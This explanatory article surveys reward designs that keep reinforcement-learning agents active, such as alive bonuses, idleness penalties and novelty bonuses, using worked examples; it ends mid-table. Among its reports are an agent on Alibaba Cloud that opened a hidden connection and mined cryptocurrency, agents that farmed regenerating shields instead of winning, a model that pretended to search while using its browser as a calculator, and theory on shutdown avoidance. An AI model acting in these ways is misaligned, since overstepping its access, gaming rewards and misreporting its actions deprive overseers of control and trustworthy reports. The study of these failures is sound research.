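# Goals that exist only to keep an agent active, and their side effects for alignment

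## What it means for a goal only to keep an agent active

An activity goal is an objective that an agent serves by continuing to act and that no outcome completes. Examples include seeking new experiences, keeping many options open, behaving in varied ways and simply not stopping. Such objectives come up mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Designers use them because a reward for finishing a task can be too rare to learn from, and a program that keeps trying new things is more likely to find it. Some researchers also propose that an activity goal is the basic motive of animals. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, people have claimed both that activity goals lead an agent to gather resources, resist shutdown or never rest, and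 that a useful agent still needs one.

### An agent in a nine-square room

Reinforcement learning models an agent as acting in steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from start to finish.

A delivery robot starts in the centre of a room of nine squares, arranged three by three. A parcel is in the south-west corner, its shelf is in the north-east corner, and a charger is in the north-west corner. A screen in the south-east corner shows a new random pattern at every step and is visible only from that square. The middle square along the west wall is a switch that turns the robot off permanently. At each step, the robot can move one square north, south, east or west, or it can wait, which is its "do nothing" action. It picks up the parcel on reaching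 it and puts it down on reaching the shelf. The battery holds ten units and starts full. Every step uses one unit, including waiting, and standing on the charger refills the battery. An empty battery also turns the robot off.

The task reward is 1 on the step that puts the parcel on the shelf and 0 on every other step. The robot's return is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counted for less:

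G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. The quickest delivery takes six steps, so its reward is discounted five times, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot first waits for two steps, the return falls to about 0.48. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the general form of this framework, the Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the next state can depend on chance.

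Being off is modeled as an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes shutdown in such models as a state that leads only to itself. It differs from waiting, after which the agent can still move. By convention, the agent gets zero reward once it is in an absorbing state, so being off is the worst state if every step outside it gives positive reward, and the best if every step gives negative reward.

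Once the parcel is on the shelf, the robot can get no more task reward. Its return from then on is zero whether it switches itself off, waits, or paces about until the battery dies, so the task reward gives it no reason to either continue or stop.

### Three tests for an activity goal

Goals in the everyday sense have an end. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent wants to achieve by its own action, and on that ground excludes open-ended improvement, such as increasing reward. Activity goals fall outside that definition too, but so does making as much money as possible, which is a different kind of thing. An activity goal meets all of these tests:

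1. No outcome completes it. The agent never reaches a state after which the objective has nothing left to offer.
2. It is indifferent between particular outcomes. Replace the parcel with a brick and the shelf with a bucket, and the score of every path through the room stays the same.
3. Stopping scores below continuing. The return from an absorbing state is lower than the best return the agent could get by going on.

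Delivering the parcel fails the first two. Five other cases show how the tests work and where they falter.

| Objective | No outcome completes it | Indifferent between outcomes | Stopping scores below continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20 °C | Yes | No | Only if the room would drift |
| Chess program: win this game | No | No | Until the game ends |
| Night-watch robot: no break-ins before dawn | No | No | Until dawn |
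| Curious explorer: see new things | Depends on the measure | Mostly | While anything new remains |
| Agent paid per step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) uses a thermostat as its example of a maintenance goal, a condition that an agent preserves over time and does not drop after first achieving it. On a mild day, the thermostat can hold its set temperature without doing anything, so a goal can be open-ended without existing only to keep an agent active.

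For the chess program, the answer depends on how its goal is worded. The goal of winning this game ends at checkmate. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) considers the goal of playing good chess, which no single game completes, and concludes that a robot with this goal should try to avoid being turned off. This goal passes the first and third tests but fails the second, because an agent with it prefers a world with good chess to a world with good draughts.

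The night-watch robot's goal is harder to judge from outside. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) separates reactive maintenance goals, where the agent restores a condition after something has violated it, from proactive ones, where the agent acts to prevent the violation. A reactive robot could sit still until the alarm rings, while a proactive one might patrol all night and look exactly like a robot that patrols for the sake of patrolling. If the owner instead rewards the robot for each round it walks, whatever happens to the building, its goal does pass all three tests, even though its route may not have changed.

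Whether the explorer passes the first test depends on how it measures novelty. Suppose the delivery robot's only reward is 1 for each square it enters for the first time. After nine squares it has nothing left to earn, so it fails the test. One of the nine squares is the off switch, so the robot's best policy is to visit the other eight first and then turn itself off. If the robot instead earned a bonus that shrank with each repeat visit but never reached zero, it would always have more to earn.

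A reward of 1 per step looks like the pure case of a goal that only keeps an agent active, but it fits only if "active" includes standing still. With γ = 0.9, continuing for ever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the robot can earn all of it by walking to the charger and waiting there. The same reward can also serve a task, depending on the environment. In Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a standard practice problem, a moving cart has to balance a hinged pole. The agent earns 1 for every step, up to 500, and the episode ends early if the pole tips by more than 12 degrees or the cart runs too far to one side. The reward for continuing is therefore a task reward here, even though the preference for an upright pole comes entirely from the rule that ends the episode. The same software offers another reward for this task, 0 per step and −1 on failure. With γ = 0.9, failing at the tenth step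 then lowers the return by about 0.39 and failing at the fiftieth by less than 0.01, so later is still better. Without discounting, early and late failures lower it equally. The tests are therefore conclusive only when applied to a reward and an environment together.

They also don't match the usual division between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of the next state, and extrinsic otherwise. By that definition, a fixed reward per step is extrinsic, though it passes all three tests. A reward for predicting the next observation accurately is intrinsic, but Lidayan and colleagues point out that it may leave an agent sitting in front of a blank wall.

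### Four families

Most proposed activity goals fall into four families. An alive bonus gives the agent a fixed reward for every step until the episode ends. A novelty bonus rewards observations that are new to the agent or that it predicts badly. Rewards for control are higher in states where the agent has more empowerment, which is the most information its actions can carry into its future observations. Rewards for varied behaviour include the entropy bonus, which rewards spreading choices over many actions, and the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent's only goal is to keep producing varied paths of actions and states.

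*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, sorting 24 objectives into curiosity, entropy and competency. Its "entropy" category covers rewards for reaching rarely visited states, which count as novelty here, and its "competency" category includes empowerment.

### Behaviour, bonus and drive

When people say that an agent "is curious" or "wants to keep going", they can mean three things. The agent may behave that way. Its designers may have trained it with a bonus, a reward added to the task reward or used in place of it. Or the trained agent may have a drive, meaning that it pursues something for its own sake. Any one of these can be true of the delivery robot without the other two.

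Suppose the designers put closed boxes on several squares and hide the parcel in a different box each morning. A robot that plans for the task reward alone will look into boxes until it finds the parcel, then stop. It behaves curiously even though it has no curiosity bonus or drive.

In another version of the example, the parcel is back in its corner, the episode ends at delivery, and the robot earns a bonus of 0.01 for each square it enters for the first time. The smallest possible detour takes two extra steps, which lowers the discounted value of the delivery from 0.59 to 0.48 and adds at most 0.02 in bonuses. The best policy is therefore to go straight to the parcel and then straight to the shelf. Rewarding the robot for entering new squares need not make it wander or give it any drive to do so.

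A robot could have the drive even if its training included no bonus. Training it to find hidden parcels, for example, might leave it seeking out unopened boxes for their own sake. In a room without boxes, it would behave like any other robot. To detect the drive, the designers would have to put the parcel in plain view, with an unopened box off to one side, and see whether the robot goes to look inside the box.

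A bonus can also make an agent very active but not very curious. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display of random digits and colours. They prove that under one common novelty bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection and keeps the display running if the horizon is at least 64 steps. The result applies to agents that maximise the bonus perfectly, and an agent still in training might learn whether the alarm will ring along the way.

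The step from bonus to drive is the most disputed. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that this doesn't guarantee an agent that values the reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things. The comparison shows that an agent trained on X doesn't necessarily want X, but such an agent could still come to want it, and a language model has already been trained on a good deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

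Experiments with simple agents show the gap. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in rooms full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar failures in grid worlds under a standard training method, and describes the policies as behaving "as if" they were pursuing the wrong goal. The qualifier is right, since we observe only behaviour. Thorstad doubts that such cases carry over to language models, which can readily explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. But a model's explanation is evidence of what it understands, and only weak evidence of what training has disposed it to do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and then different behaviour in deployment.

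### Two side effects, and a third thing that resembles them

Restlessness is continuing to act when no remaining action serves the task. The robot that paces after delivering the parcel is restless. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which catalogues agent failures, calls one version of this a "termination miss", in which an assistant keeps reasoning or calling tools after it has produced its final answer.

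An agent can keep acting without having a goal to stay active. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke the working environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. In the cases that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, yet a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completed tasks, but this is a conjecture because they did not vary the training. Still, when they gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep acting. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool.

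Resource acquisition is gathering more energy, access, money or computing power than the task needs, and it is distinct from restlessness. Delivering the parcel takes six steps and the battery holds ten units, so a robot that goes to the charger first is acquiring resources, but it is not restless if it then delivers the parcel and switches itself off. The robot that paces until its battery dies is restless but has acquired nothing.

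*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a real case from training a language-model agent on Alibaba Cloud. Firewall alerts led the team to episodes in which the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks. The team calls these "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. That is a guess about motive, since the paper identifies no goal that the mining served.

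Wanting to survive in order to finish a task is a different case. While the robot carries the parcel, it has a reason to avoid the off switch, because being switched off would lose it the value of the delivery. That reason ends when the parcel reaches the shelf. Omohundro's chess robot has the same kind of reason, except that its task never ends. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the same chess goal would also make the robot want computing power and money, since both would improve its play. Because the task is so open-ended, it is hard to tell which resources the robot needs and which are surplus.

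An agent with an activity goal may also avoid shutdown, but it would do so as a means to more activity. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent whose only objective was varied action, in four rooms with a food source in each. It lost one unit of energy per step and could not move once it had none. When its energy was low, it went to the food with little variation, and when it had energy in store, it roamed all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one source. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reverses the usual view by treating rewarding things as useful because they keep the agent out of states, such as death, that allow little or no further action. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) formalizes the idea by giving every terminal state a value of zero, since no more varied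 paths can start there.

An agent that avoids shutdown need not hoard resources. Thorstad observes that the best-known theorems on this subject concern shutdown, and that the further claim that agents will accumulate resources rests on a conjecture. In the nine-square room, the robot rewarded per step needs only one charger to stay on forever, and a second would not increase its return of ten.

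## Rewards for staying alive and penalties for idleness

The robot in the nine-square room received a reward for each step but had no parcel to deliver. Designers usually add an alive bonus to a task reward, and the two conflict when finishing the task also ends the episode.

### When staying on is worth more than finishing

Let c be the alive bonus per step and G the payment for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. An agent standing next to the goal can finish now and collect G, or it can wait one step, collect c and face the same choice again. Waiting multiplies the value of G by γ, so the agent gains by it if

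c + γG > G, or c > G(1 − γ).

If an agent receives a bonus c at each step and discounts future reward by a factor γ, waiting forever is worth c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The agent does better to wait forever than to finish at once if this sum exceeds G, the reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99 and G = 10, the break-even bonus is 0.1 per step. At 0.05 per step, waiting forever is worth 5, so the agent finishes at once. At 0.2, it is worth 20, twice as much as the goal, so the agent never finishes.

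There is no compromise between these two policies. With a reward of 0.2 per step, finishing after k steps is worth 20 − 10 × 0.99ᵏ. This value always rises with k, from 10 for finishing at once to about 16.3 for finishing after 100 steps and higher beyond that. A time limit doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that knows the limit waits beside the goal and finishes only on the last permitted step.

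The break-even bonus also depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. It is 1 per step with γ = 0.9, so a bonus of 0.2 does no harm, but it falls to 0.01 with γ = 0.999. When designers raise γ so that an agent takes distant rewards into account, they also lower the bonus at which it stops finishing tasks.

Now make the constant negative, at −0.2 per step, and put the agent beside a pit that ends the episode at no cost. If the goal is n steps away, walking there and collecting 10 is worth

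30 × 0.99ⁿ − 20.

The value of walking to the goal is just above zero when the goal is 40 steps away and just below zero at 41. The pit is worth zero, so the agent prefers it to any goal more than about 40 steps away. Without the pit, the agent would walk to the goal from any distance, because the alternative, wandering forever, is worth −20. A step penalty meant to make an agent hurry can therefore make it jump into a pit when the goal is far away.

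Both results depend on the convention that an absorbing state gives zero reward. If every episode had the same length whatever the agent did, a constant reward per step would add the same amount to every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged. A suitable reward at termination also cancels the effect.

### The same result for ideal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for an idealised agent that maximises return perfectly, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. The paper defines death as the point after which the environment sends the agent no further observation or reward. In its models, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of dying at that step. The reward for death remains zero when a designer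 shifts all the other rewards up or down.

Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes an agent that avoided death seek it. The same shift would make no difference in the standard setting, where the probabilities always add up to 1. Neither theorem covers rewards of mixed sign, as in the example of the pit, where whether the agent avoids death depends on how far away the goal is.

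Martin and colleagues also consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it exactly. AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and only its own death would count as evidence of danger. If each step carries a 10% risk of death, each step AIXI survives cuts the ratio of its belief in the true environment to its belief in a safe but otherwise identical one by a tenth. After 20 steps, the ratio is about 12% of its starting value. In the long run, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive on the path it is taking, however dangerous the path is. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Positive rewards therefore give AIXI a reason to avoid death but don't help it estimate the risk accurately.

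Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wants to end would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself. The agent would also be useful only until it found a way to do so.

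### Alive bonuses in practice

Robotics researchers use alive bonuses largely because their other reward terms can teach a robot to end the episode early. Rewards for legged robots typically include many small penalties, for instance for jerky steps or dragging feet. A robot that can't yet walk gets little besides these penalties, so if a fall ends the episode, its best policy is to fall early. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from recordings of human motion, counters this with a constant positive reward per step, which discourages early termination and keeps the total reward positive. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) gives its robot a reward of 1 per step for a slightly different purpose, "to prioritize survival over following commands in challenging situations". For example, a robot told to cross rough ground quickly should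 disobey if it would otherwise fall.

The bonus can evidently be too small as well as too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step for a simulated two-legged walker, and scored all the trained walkers without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. With no bonus, the learning algorithm struggled too much to discover a basic gait, and with too large a bonus, it exploited the bonus and neglected the other reward terms. The experiment used only one body and one algorithm, so the value 1 has no general significance.

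Whether an alive bonus makes an agent active depends on what it takes to stay alive. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), an agent in a small grid world had to find food, avoid poison and regulate its energy. Trained only on rewards for survival, it learned to live longer than an agent that acted at random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 per step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout. The player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle and loses a life by missing the ball. An agent that keeps itself alive therefore breaks bricks along the way, so its score is weak evidence that it has learned anything about bricks. They add that an agent given negative rewards tries to end the game as fast as it can. Because of these effects, they hid the end of the episode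 from their own curiosity-driven agents.

An agent can also put off finishing a task without an alive bonus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, including one from an older experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again, repeatedly, instead of destroying the units. Because they could keep collecting this reward for progress, prolonging the battle earned them more than winning it, just as endless delay earned more than reaching the goal in the calculation above.

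### A hidden alive bonus in imitation learning

Designers sometimes build in an alive bonus or a step penalty without intending to. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. One common method trains a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Some systems calculate this reward as −log(1 − D), which is never negative and so can act as an alive bonus, while others use log D, which is never positive and so can act as a step penalty.

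Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that this choice can matter more than the demonstrations. Their example has an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and from there to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. Under the positive formula, an ideal discriminator pays about 0.30 for the move from state 1 to state 2 and 0.48 for the move to the goal. It pays roughly nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ = 0.99, the two paths are worth:

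- Expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77
- Loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The loop earns more reward than the expert's path even though the discriminator classifies the backward step as wrong. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for the first move were below about 2% of the reward for the last one, and here it is 63%.

Kostrikov and colleagues then tried an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for everything, so every step gave the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the resulting agent scored around 1000, about a third of the expert's score. Without any demonstrations, it still did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to act quickly, the same positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula allows rewards of either sign, but they are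 mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's. Agents then often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

They fixed this by having the discriminator score the absorbing state as well, so that the agent gets a learned reward after an episode ends instead of an automatic zero. The Hopper result also casts some doubt on reported successes of imitation learning on walking tasks, because part of the score may come from the hidden alive bonus.

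### Penalties for doing nothing

An idleness penalty reduces an agent's reward on each step when the agent does nothing. People use it, like an alive bonus, to keep an agent active, but the two differ in how they affect the reward for rest and survival. The table compares them with a movement bonus, which is a reward for each step on which the agent moves. All three are set at 0.1.

| What the agent does on a step | Alive bonus | Idleness penalty | Movement bonus |
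|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, usefully or not | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Waits | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Is switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alive bonus lets the delivery robot rest at the charger, but an idleness penalty lowers its score for resting. Because the penalty doesn't reward survival, pacing about and switching itself off both score zero once the robot has delivered the parcel. The penalty therefore fails the third test for an activity goal, that stopping scores below continuing, whenever the agent can reach an off switch. If the agent has no way to stop, the penalty keeps it moving.

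The movement bonus is the sum of the other two columns, and it makes an agent both restless and reluctant to stop. But if episodes have a fixed length, it differs from the idleness penalty only by a constant, so the two have the same best policy.

Designers add idleness penalties because standing still is easy to learn and often earns a good reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a competition to make a simulated body with a prosthetic leg walk. One team's agents learned to stand still instead, so the team multiplied the original penalty for not moving by eight, up to a cap. Standing still then scored slightly below zero, while walking at the right speed still earned 10.

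Discounting can also make an agent put off its work. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its main reward for being at a target at the end of the episode, and received penalties along the way that were larger when it walked. Since the time of the reward was fixed, walking later reduced the discounted penalty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty postponed by 100 steps counts for only 37% as much. The designers added a small penalty for waiting, but only while the robot was far from its target, so it could still rest once it arrived. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) similarly allows for rest. It encourages stepping by rewarding the robot for having just one foot on the ground, but doesn't apply this reward when the command is to stand.

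A cruder penalty can make pointless movement the least penalised option. In *MAPPER* (2020), a method for steering many robots across a grid with moving obstacles, the penalty is 0.5 per step for waiting and 0.1 for moving. A robot that returns to the square it has just left is penalised a further 0.3, to discourage oscillation. A robot that ought to let an obstacle pass therefore loses 0.5 per step by standing still, but only 0.4 by shuttling between two squares and 0.1 by circling a block of four, leaving aside a separate penalty for straying from the planned route. Robots also move needlessly for other reasons. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot often rotated on the spot until time ran out, before its designers had introduced any penalty for staying put. They then penalised it for remaining in one small area for more than three steps. This covered turning on the spot, which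 a penalty on the "wait" action alone would have missed.

Recent language models provide a clearer case of empty activity, although the cause seems to have been a reward for acting rather than a penalty for idleness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", which first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. The evidence about the cause is second-hand. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes OpenAI as blaming a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. If that is correct, the model learned an easy action that counted as using the tool.

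The developers of Kimi K2.5 anticipated a similar problem. Their model can split a task among copies called subagents, but in training it tended to work alone, so they added a bonus for launching subagents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that such a bonus can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the model launches many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The developers therefore also rewarded completed subtasks, and they reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training.

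*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises a language-model agent for commands that do nothing, for fixed delays, and for any turn before the last that contains no executable action. These penalties are meant to stop the agent from padding its work with empty steps. This part of the score never rewards a step, because the agent could learn to exploit that reward. One drawback is that the penalty for delays gives the agent a reason to run some other command when it needs to wait for a program to finish.

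Penalties can also cause idleness. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for unwanted actions and found that, without an outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run because the agents learned that doing nothing was the safest way to avoid a penalty. The paper advises designers to penalise only actions, never inaction, and to rely on the outcome reward to keep the agent working. An outcome reward gives an agent a reason to act only until the task is done, whereas an idleness penalty still penalises it for resting afterwards.

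## Rewards for novelty and surprise

An alive bonus stays the same from step to step, but a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so it changes as the agent learns, and some versions shrink to zero. Designers usually add the novelty bonus to the task reward, so on each step the agent receives e + βi, where e is the task reward, i is the novelty bonus and β sets how much novelty counts.

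### Four ways to compute the bonus

The simplest method counts visits. On its nth visit to a state, the agent gets a bonus of 1/√n, or in some systems 1/n. Under the first formula, a square in the robot's room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails when states rarely recur. A robot with a camera almost never records the same image twice, so every image would count as new. Designers then use a pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar the current image is from a model of past ones.

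Another method rewards prediction error. The agent carries a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. If the model gave probability p to what the agent then saw, the bonus is

i = −log₂ p.

Surprise in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave an event. An event the model treated as certain gives 0 bits, a fair coin toss gives 1, and an event with probability 1/16 gives 4. For images, programs usually measure surprise as the squared distance between the predicted image and the observed one, often after compressing both.

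In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) base the bonus on predicting arbitrary numbers computed from the observation itself, rather than what happens next. A neural network with random weights, the target, turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x) and is never trained. A second network, the predictor, learns to guess those numbers, and the bonus is its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Suppose the target turns the robot's view of the shelf into (0.3, −0.8). An untrained predictor might guess (0.1, 0.2), for a bonus of 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04. After training on several visits it might guess (0.28, −0.7), and the bonus drops to about 0.01. The method works because a network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data.

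The remaining approach rewards improvement instead of error. Learning progress compares the model before and after it has learned from an observation. If the update raises the probability of that observation from 1/4 to 1/2, the bonus is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about which world it is in:

i = Σ p_new(w) log₂ (p_new(w) / p_old(w)),

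where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Let the parcel be in one of four closed boxes, each equally likely. Finding it in the first box moves one belief from 1/4 to 1 and earns 2 bits. Finding that box empty leaves three boxes at 1/3 each and earns 0.42 bits. Once the robot knows where the parcel is, opening the other boxes earns nothing.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove how prediction error and information gain are related for an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly:

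expected surprise = expected information gain + noise.

Noise is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the first toss brings 1 bit of expected surprise, of which 0.28 bits is information about the bias and 0.72 bits is noise. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still brings 1 bit of expected surprise, but only 0.007 bits of it is information.

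### Curious agents without a task

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. The researchers also hid the end of each episode from the agents, so a death looked like any other transition. They used the game score only to measure the results.

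The agents beat random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they compressed the images. Random play is a low bar, and the curious agents failed to beat it in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. More impressively, the Mario agent, trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once, reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, arrange their work so that progress leads to new sights. If so, the scores show that curiosity suits environments that people built to be interesting, and they are weak evidence that it would work in other places, such as a warehouse.

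The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, running out of lives also restored the wall of bricks to its familiar shape. The agents were avoiding predictable states, so their behavior depended on what followed death. If each death had opened a new, randomly drawn level, the same bonus would have rewarded dying. Permanent shutdown is a different case, and none of these agents faced a choice about it. The bonus is a squared error, which is never negative, so by the theorem of Martin and colleagues, an agent that knew shutdown meant zero reward forever would have reason to avoid it.

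In two-player Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles. A player normally scores by ending the rally, but these agents had no reason to end one, and their rallies grew longer as training went on. Eventually the rallies hit a limit of the emulator, the program that imitates the old game console. The emulator then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the paddle controls.

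The agents trained with random network distillation usually had a task reward as well. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare, they averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. But once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often started playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues, who call this "dancing with skulls", suggest that such states stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

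The account of the dancing is based on watching the agent and includes no count of how often it happened. The dancing is also not a pure case of restlessness, because the game still held rewards that the agent had not found, and meddling with unfamiliar objects is one way to find them. Still, it shows what a bonus for rare states can lead an agent to do once it has run out of known tasks.

### The noisy television

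Suppose the screen in the robot's room draws its random patterns from 16 equally likely ones. Each pattern then brings 4 bits of surprise, however much the robot practices. Once the robot can predict everything else in the room, the screen is its only source of prediction error. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The remedy is to reward a fall in error instead of error itself.

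The 2018 study of 54 environments tested the thought experiment in a maze. The agent had to find its way through nine rooms to a goal that gave the only task reward. It never got there without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but with the task reward still in place, some agents came to reach the goal consistently after long training.

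Noise can also come from an agent's own controls. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction error ended up oscillating between two rooms and scored 400. The game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in after its next step. This unpredictability unintentionally rewarded the agent for moving back and forth.

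Since noise and information both contribute to surprise, a repair has to remove the noise and keep the information. An early method compresses each image to keep only what helps identify the agent's own action. That filters out flickering lights and rustling leaves, but it fails if the agent holds the remote control, as in the maze. Random network distillation avoids the problem because its prediction target is always the same for a given image, but it has trouble when the images themselves are always new. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested agents that searched a maze for a red box and could watch fresh white noise at any moment. Random network distillation did poorly. Adding a memory that reduces the bonus for surprises resembling earlier ones raised its average return by around 25%, to 0.9. An agent with no bonus scored 0.85, higher than the other curious agents.

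Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train the model to predict how noisy each outcome will be, and subtract that estimate from the prediction error. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus from plain prediction error stayed larger for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became equal for both.

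Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to the idea of 1991. In their method, learning progress monitoring, one network predicts the next observation and another estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is

i = expected log error before the update − log error now.

The bonus is ln 4, or about 1.39, if the error on a doorway falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and zero if the error on a television stays at 0.25. On the digits, this bonus reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. The noise-subtracting bonus took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pairs until then.

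Hou and colleagues' method explores less than some alternatives when there is no noise. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, it covered 76% of the possible states without noise, while a rival that rewards disagreement among several models covered 91%. When an extra action produced random observations, their method covered 67% and the rival 61%. Coverage with the bonus based on the agent's own actions fell from 91% to 13%.

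Later work has not settled the question. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports an agent that covered every state of a large grid despite a noisy region. But Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no bonus calculated from a finite number of a sequence model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their own best formula has a bias that longer runs do not remove.

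### Which bonuses run dry

The four methods differ most in what they leave an agent to do after it has learned its surroundings.

| Bonus | In a fully learned world without noise | Beside noise that never repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Stays at its maximum |
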